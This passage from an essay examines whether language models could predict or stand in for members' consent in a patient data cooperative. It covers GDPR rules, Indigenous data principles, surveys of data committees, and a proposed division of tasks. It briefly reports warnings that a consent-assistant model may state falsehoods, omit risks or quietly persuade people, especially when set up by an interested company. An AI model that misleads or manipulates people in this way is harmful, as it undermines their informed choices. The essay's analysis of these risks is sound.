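The dilemma seems a little too simple, since ten weak clues may together support a prediction that none supports alone. But retrieval has a clear advantage for a data committee because the mother can confirm, correct or take back her own words, whereas a bare 83% chance of refusal contains no statement for her to correct.

Earp and colleagues mostly defend their proposal by comparing it with current practice. They note that decades of campaigns have persuaded relatively few people to write instructions, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning brings care closer to patients' goals. Relatives are unreliable, and some patients have none. An imperfect predictor could still be an improvement if its use is optional and people remain responsible for the decision.

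This is a reasonable argument for the woman in the vegetative state, but most of it doesn't carry over to the cooperative.

| | Patient who has lost capacity | Member of the cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone ask her? | No | Usually |
| Can anyone check the prediction? | Never with certainty | Yes, by asking her |
| What does waiting cost? | Possibly her health | Usually a later start for a study |
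| Who is the decision meant to benefit? | Her | Often the applicant or future patients |

*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article about extending such tools to children, likewise explains that doctors should be guided by the wishes of adults who have capacity, and should use guesses about what someone would have decided only after that person has lost capacity.

The two cases also differ in what a predictor should look for. Earp and colleagues agree with one critic that a P4 should look for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused it herself. If a morbid fear of needles had kept her from accepting a drug she had good reason to want, the predictor should recommend the drug. A committee can't override a capable member's refusal in this way. If the mother's refusal seems to conflict with her hope for better asthma care, someone can point this out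 to her, but the committee must still respect her refusal.

A few members are in the patient's position, such as someone with advanced dementia. The cooperative needs to ask whoever can legally decide for them. Retrieval could help the person deciding by finding what the member used to say about her data.

### Studies without participants

Researchers have had a similar debate about whether models can replace study volunteers. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) collects proposals from several fields to replace volunteers with "silicon samples" or "synthetic AI participants", and mentions a company that advertises user research "without the users". It argues that models can simulate language and help researchers explore ideas, but can't replace human participants.

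*The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024) raises technical objections to replacing people with models, which could fade as models improve, and others that would apply even to a perfect simulation. Developers invite the public to help design AI partly to share power with them. If models replace those people, the developers keep all the power and can still claim to have heard from everyone.

Simulations built from long interviews have since become fairly good at predicting people's survey answers. That weakens the technical objections but not the objection about power. A cooperative that replaced its evening meetings with 1,000 accurate simulations would get much the same count of opinions, but its members would lose the chance to stand up and make the firm change its offer.

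### Committees, silence and fatigue

It is reasonable to demand more from a model than from a data committee, even though committees already approve uses that most members never hear about. A committee gets its authority from the members, who adopted the charter that set it up, can question it at a meeting, and can vote it out. If members dislike a model's decisions, they have to find the people who chose the model and let it decide.

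Real committees often fall short of this description. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 34% of respondents said their committee had no terms of reference, the document that sets out its powers. Twenty-five percent said their committee "rarely" consults the original consent form when it judges a request, and 12% said it "never" does. A model that always found the relevant clause would serve the people who signed those forms better than a committee that never looks. This is a good reason to give the committee a model, but it doesn't justify replacing the committee with one.

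A harder problem is that most members won't answer. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 vote on the drug firm's offer, 110 for and 90 against, and a model predicts that the other 800 would vote 300 for and 500 against. Adding the predictions to the votes turns a narrow approval into a refusal by 590 to 410, so predictions about members who didn't vote override the decision of those who did.

Most members may well oppose the offer, but the cooperative can act on that suspicion without counting predicted votes. It can set a minimum turnout in advance and, if a vote falls short, telephone some of the members who didn't vote, starting with those the model predicts will object. If turnout is still too low, the members' own rule, which they have at least had a chance to read, determines what happens next.

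Members would also tire of being asked about every proposal. Twelve proposals a year, at ten minutes each, would take 1,000 members a total of 2,000 hours. Few would keep it up, and those who did might start clicking "yes" without reading. An annual form with standing instructions, such as "universities may use my inhaler readings but companies must ask me", would take each member perhaps 15 minutes, or 250 hours in total. The cooperative would then have to contact members only about uses their instructions don't cover.

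A model could draft a member's answers on the form from her past comments, and she could then correct and approve them. Two of the commentators discussed by Earp and colleagues suggested a similar use for a P4, which would fill in a patient's advance instructions while she is still well so that she can correct and approve them. The member's approval would turn the model's guesses into her own decisions, provided she reads them. Pre-filled answers make it easy to sign without reading, so questions about companies and payment should start blank.

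Members could also hand over some decisions. Earp and colleagues want people to choose in advance whether a predictor may be used for them, what it may draw on and how much its answer should count. A member might sign a statement that her digital representative can vote for her on university studies for one year. Its votes would carry her authority because she appointed it, even if it were sometimes wrong, just as a human proxy's would. A perfectly accurate model she had never appointed would have no authority to vote for her. Her permission would cover the kinds of study she had in mind when she signed, which wouldn't include the drug firm's contract.

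Finally, a model can reduce the work of consenting. *Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) considers language models that explain a clinical study to possible participants, who then decide for themselves. The model could answer questions at any hour, translate, and check people's understanding by asking them to explain the study back. When Allen and colleagues wrote, nobody had built such a language model for research consent, and the one study that claimed to have done so had used a system with fixed replies.

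They warn that the model may state something false or leave out a risk that the participant didn't ask about, so they would have it work within a platform that presents every required fact at least once. They also warn that it may persuade people without their noticing, especially if a company with a stake in the answer has set it up. The cooperative should therefore run any such assistant itself and not accept one from the drug firm. It should also keep the transcripts, with members' permission, so that someone can check what the assistant told them.

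### What the rules require

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Its preamble adds that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity don't count. Consent to the use of health data must be explicit. People can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, although earlier uses remain lawful. A model's prediction of what a community member wants can't meet the definition of consent, because the member hasn't said or done anything.

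The GDPR allows some research and public-health work on legal grounds other than consent, with safeguards. In those cases a committee could use a model's predictions as evidence of what community members would find acceptable, as long as it didn't record them as consent.

Two newer EU laws take opposite approaches to the individual's role:

- The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, created a voluntary register for "data altruism". Non-profit organisations on it collect data that people donate for purposes such as health research. They need consent to use personal data, and must give people tools to grant and withdraw it.
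- The European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on research and other secondary uses are due to apply from March 2029. Public bodies will issue permits to use health records, and patients will be able to opt out. The regulation also bans certain purposes, including changing people's insurance premiums, so the asthma cooperative's insurer would probably fail whatever the members thought.

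In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and to the rules on data altruism. A cooperative should check the text in force before relying on these details.

For Indigenous peoples, consent is collective as well as individual. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted in 2007, refers to free, prior and informed consent, which a people gives through its own representative institutions. "Free" means without pressure, and "prior" means before the project begins. The declaration isn't a treaty, so its force depends largely on national law. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), published in 2019 by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, apply similar ideas to data. They aren't law either, but an institution can commit to them.

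The principle of authority to control bears most directly on language models. A university couldn't satisfy it by training a model on a tribe's published statements and treating its output as the tribe's approval, however well the model did on tests. The tribe's council could decide to use such a model to prepare for a meeting. In the Havasupai case, even signatures on a broad consent form didn't give the researchers the tribe's agreement to what they later did.

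### What committee members would hand over

Data committee members want help with paperwork more than with decisions. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 86% saw record-keeping as a potential benefit of using software in reviews, 71% saw consistency as one and 63% saw speed as one, while 9% saw no benefit. The most common worry, at 49%, was that the software would be too complicated or annoying to use, while 29% doubted it would save much time and 26% were concerned about security.

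The survey also asked whether respondents would be interested in a system that approves or rejects requests with no human review. They could choose more than one answer.

| Answer | Share of 35 respondents |
|---|---|
| Interested, but unsure of the technicalities | 46% |
| Yes, for data open to general research | 29% |
| Yes, for data with broad consent and no restrictions | 26% |
| Yes, for data limited to health research | 17% |
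| Yes, for data limited to research on one disease | 14% |
| Yes, for research on ancestry and population origins | 11% |
| Not at all interested | 23% |

Interest was lower where the permission was narrower, and lowest for ancestry research, one of the uses that offended the Havasupai. Lawson and colleagues write that 60% supported automatic decisions for three of these categories, but that figure appears to be the sum of the rows for general, health and single-disease research. Some people probably ticked more than one, so the true share could be between 29% and 60%.

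All 17 committee members interviewed by Rahimzadeh and colleagues rejected full automation. The interviews and the survey covered different questions, so this does not necessarily contradict the survey. When people have agreed to any research use, they have already made most of the decision, and software only has to confirm that the request is for research. Full automation would also let software decide requests that depend on judgement. The interviewees objected to that most strongly when the judgement concerned privacy, the purpose of a study or possible harm to groups.

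They did want software to flag missing documents, verify applicants' identities and ask for further information. One thought it "almost impossible" for a growing programme to manage without some automation to support human decisions. Others first wanted to know how research participants and the public would react, and one preferred to wait because nobody knew what the country's citizens thought of automatic decisions.

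Both studies date from 2022 and concern rule-based tools. Some respondents came from a working group that the researchers led, which may have made them more favourable to new tools than other committee members. But committee members may also be inclined to think that committees are necessary. Neither study included the people whose data would be used.

### When a recommendation becomes the decision

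If a committee accepts whatever the model recommends, keeping people in charge makes little difference. Earp and colleagues warned in 2024 that a language model can sound equally confident whether or not it has good evidence, so relatives and doctors might give its answers too much weight. Critics of their proposal, quoted in their 2026 reply, add that a direct answer to a painful question is hard to resist. A relative who disagrees may also feel she has to prove the model wrong.

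These arguments come without any measurement of how often people go along with a wrong recommendation. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. Officials seemed to stay close to a government tool's list of consultation themes when they saw the list first, and some people in the phone experiment came to accept decisions more lenient than their own. Both results have other possible explanations, and neither involved a committee that had to answer to its members.

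The cooperative could measure deference itself. It would pick 20 old or invented proposals that members clearly refused and give them to reviewers who haven't seen them before. Half the reviewers would get no recommendation and the other half would get a false "approve" with plausible reasons:

deference = approval rate with the false recommendation − approval rate without it

If reviewers approve 25% of the proposals on their own and 55% with the recommendation, the deference is 30 percentage points. The reviewers should agree to the exercise beforehand, though they needn't know which recommendations are false.

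The safety of the arrangement depends partly on how many of the model's mistakes reviewers catch. In the invented test of 200 proposals, the model accepted 20 of the 40 that members refused. If reviewers catch half of those mistakes, ten of the 40 refused proposals (25%) are still approved. One panel of members, working without a model, did no worse than this when its decisions were compared with the other panel's.

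Several practices should reduce deference, although the cooperative would have to test them too. Reviewers can write down their own verdict before they see the model's. The model can present the relevant clauses and the arguments on each side without a verdict, much like Marchegiani's retrieval tool. Reviewers also shouldn't have to write a longer explanation when they disagree with a recommendation than when they accept it, because that would make agreeing easier.

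### Roles for the asthma cooperative

The cooperative could make its secretary, an officer whom members elect, the named person who signs each decision and can switch the model off.

| Task | What the model may do | Who decides | Notice and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding clauses, past decisions and members' comments | Do it alone | Nobody needs to | Committee members can search for themselves and report anything missing |
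| Checking a proposal for missing facts | Do it alone, and send the applicant standard questions | The secretary, if the applicant disputes a question | The applicant can ask for a person |
| Explaining a proposal to members | Answer questions from a text the committee has approved | Each member decides for herself | Members can ask to speak to a person, and the secretary corrects errors |
| Renewing an approved study on the same terms | Recommend | One committee member | Members have 14 days to object, and any objection sends it to the full committee |
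| A new use that the documents clearly permit | Recommend, after reviewers have recorded their own view | The committee | Members hear before any data leaves, and 20 of them can demand a vote |
| A use on which the documents are silent or conflict | Set out the arguments and predict where members will disagree | The members, by vote after discussion | The result includes the objections, and members can appeal over procedure |
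| A use outside what a member signed | Find the form she signed | That member, or whoever can legally decide for her | She can refuse or withdraw |

The numbers, such as 14 days and 20 members, are examples, and members should set their own. Whatever numbers they choose, the notice should arrive before the records leave, because an appeal afterwards may come too late. The people who hear an appeal shouldn't be those who made the decision, and they should see the proposal itself as well as the model's summary.

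Allen and colleagues argue that researchers who use a model to seek consent should remain as accountable as if they had sought it themselves. The same should apply to the secretary. If the model overlooks the promise that insurers won't see the records, and they get access, the model's mistake explains what went wrong, but the cooperative has still broken its promise. The secretary therefore needs enough time to check the model's work, and the power to delay a decision when more time is needed.

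The last two rows of the table can both apply to one proposal. A vote can commit the cooperative to a contract with the drug firm, but it can't change what members consented to. Those who signed the older form agreed only to "asthma research", and some may not have meant that to include a commercial product. If the vote passes, the cooperative should ask each of them and leave out the records of anyone who refuses or doesn't reply. It should also tell everyone who agrees that withdrawing later would stop the firm from using their records again, but might not remove what its model had already learned from them.
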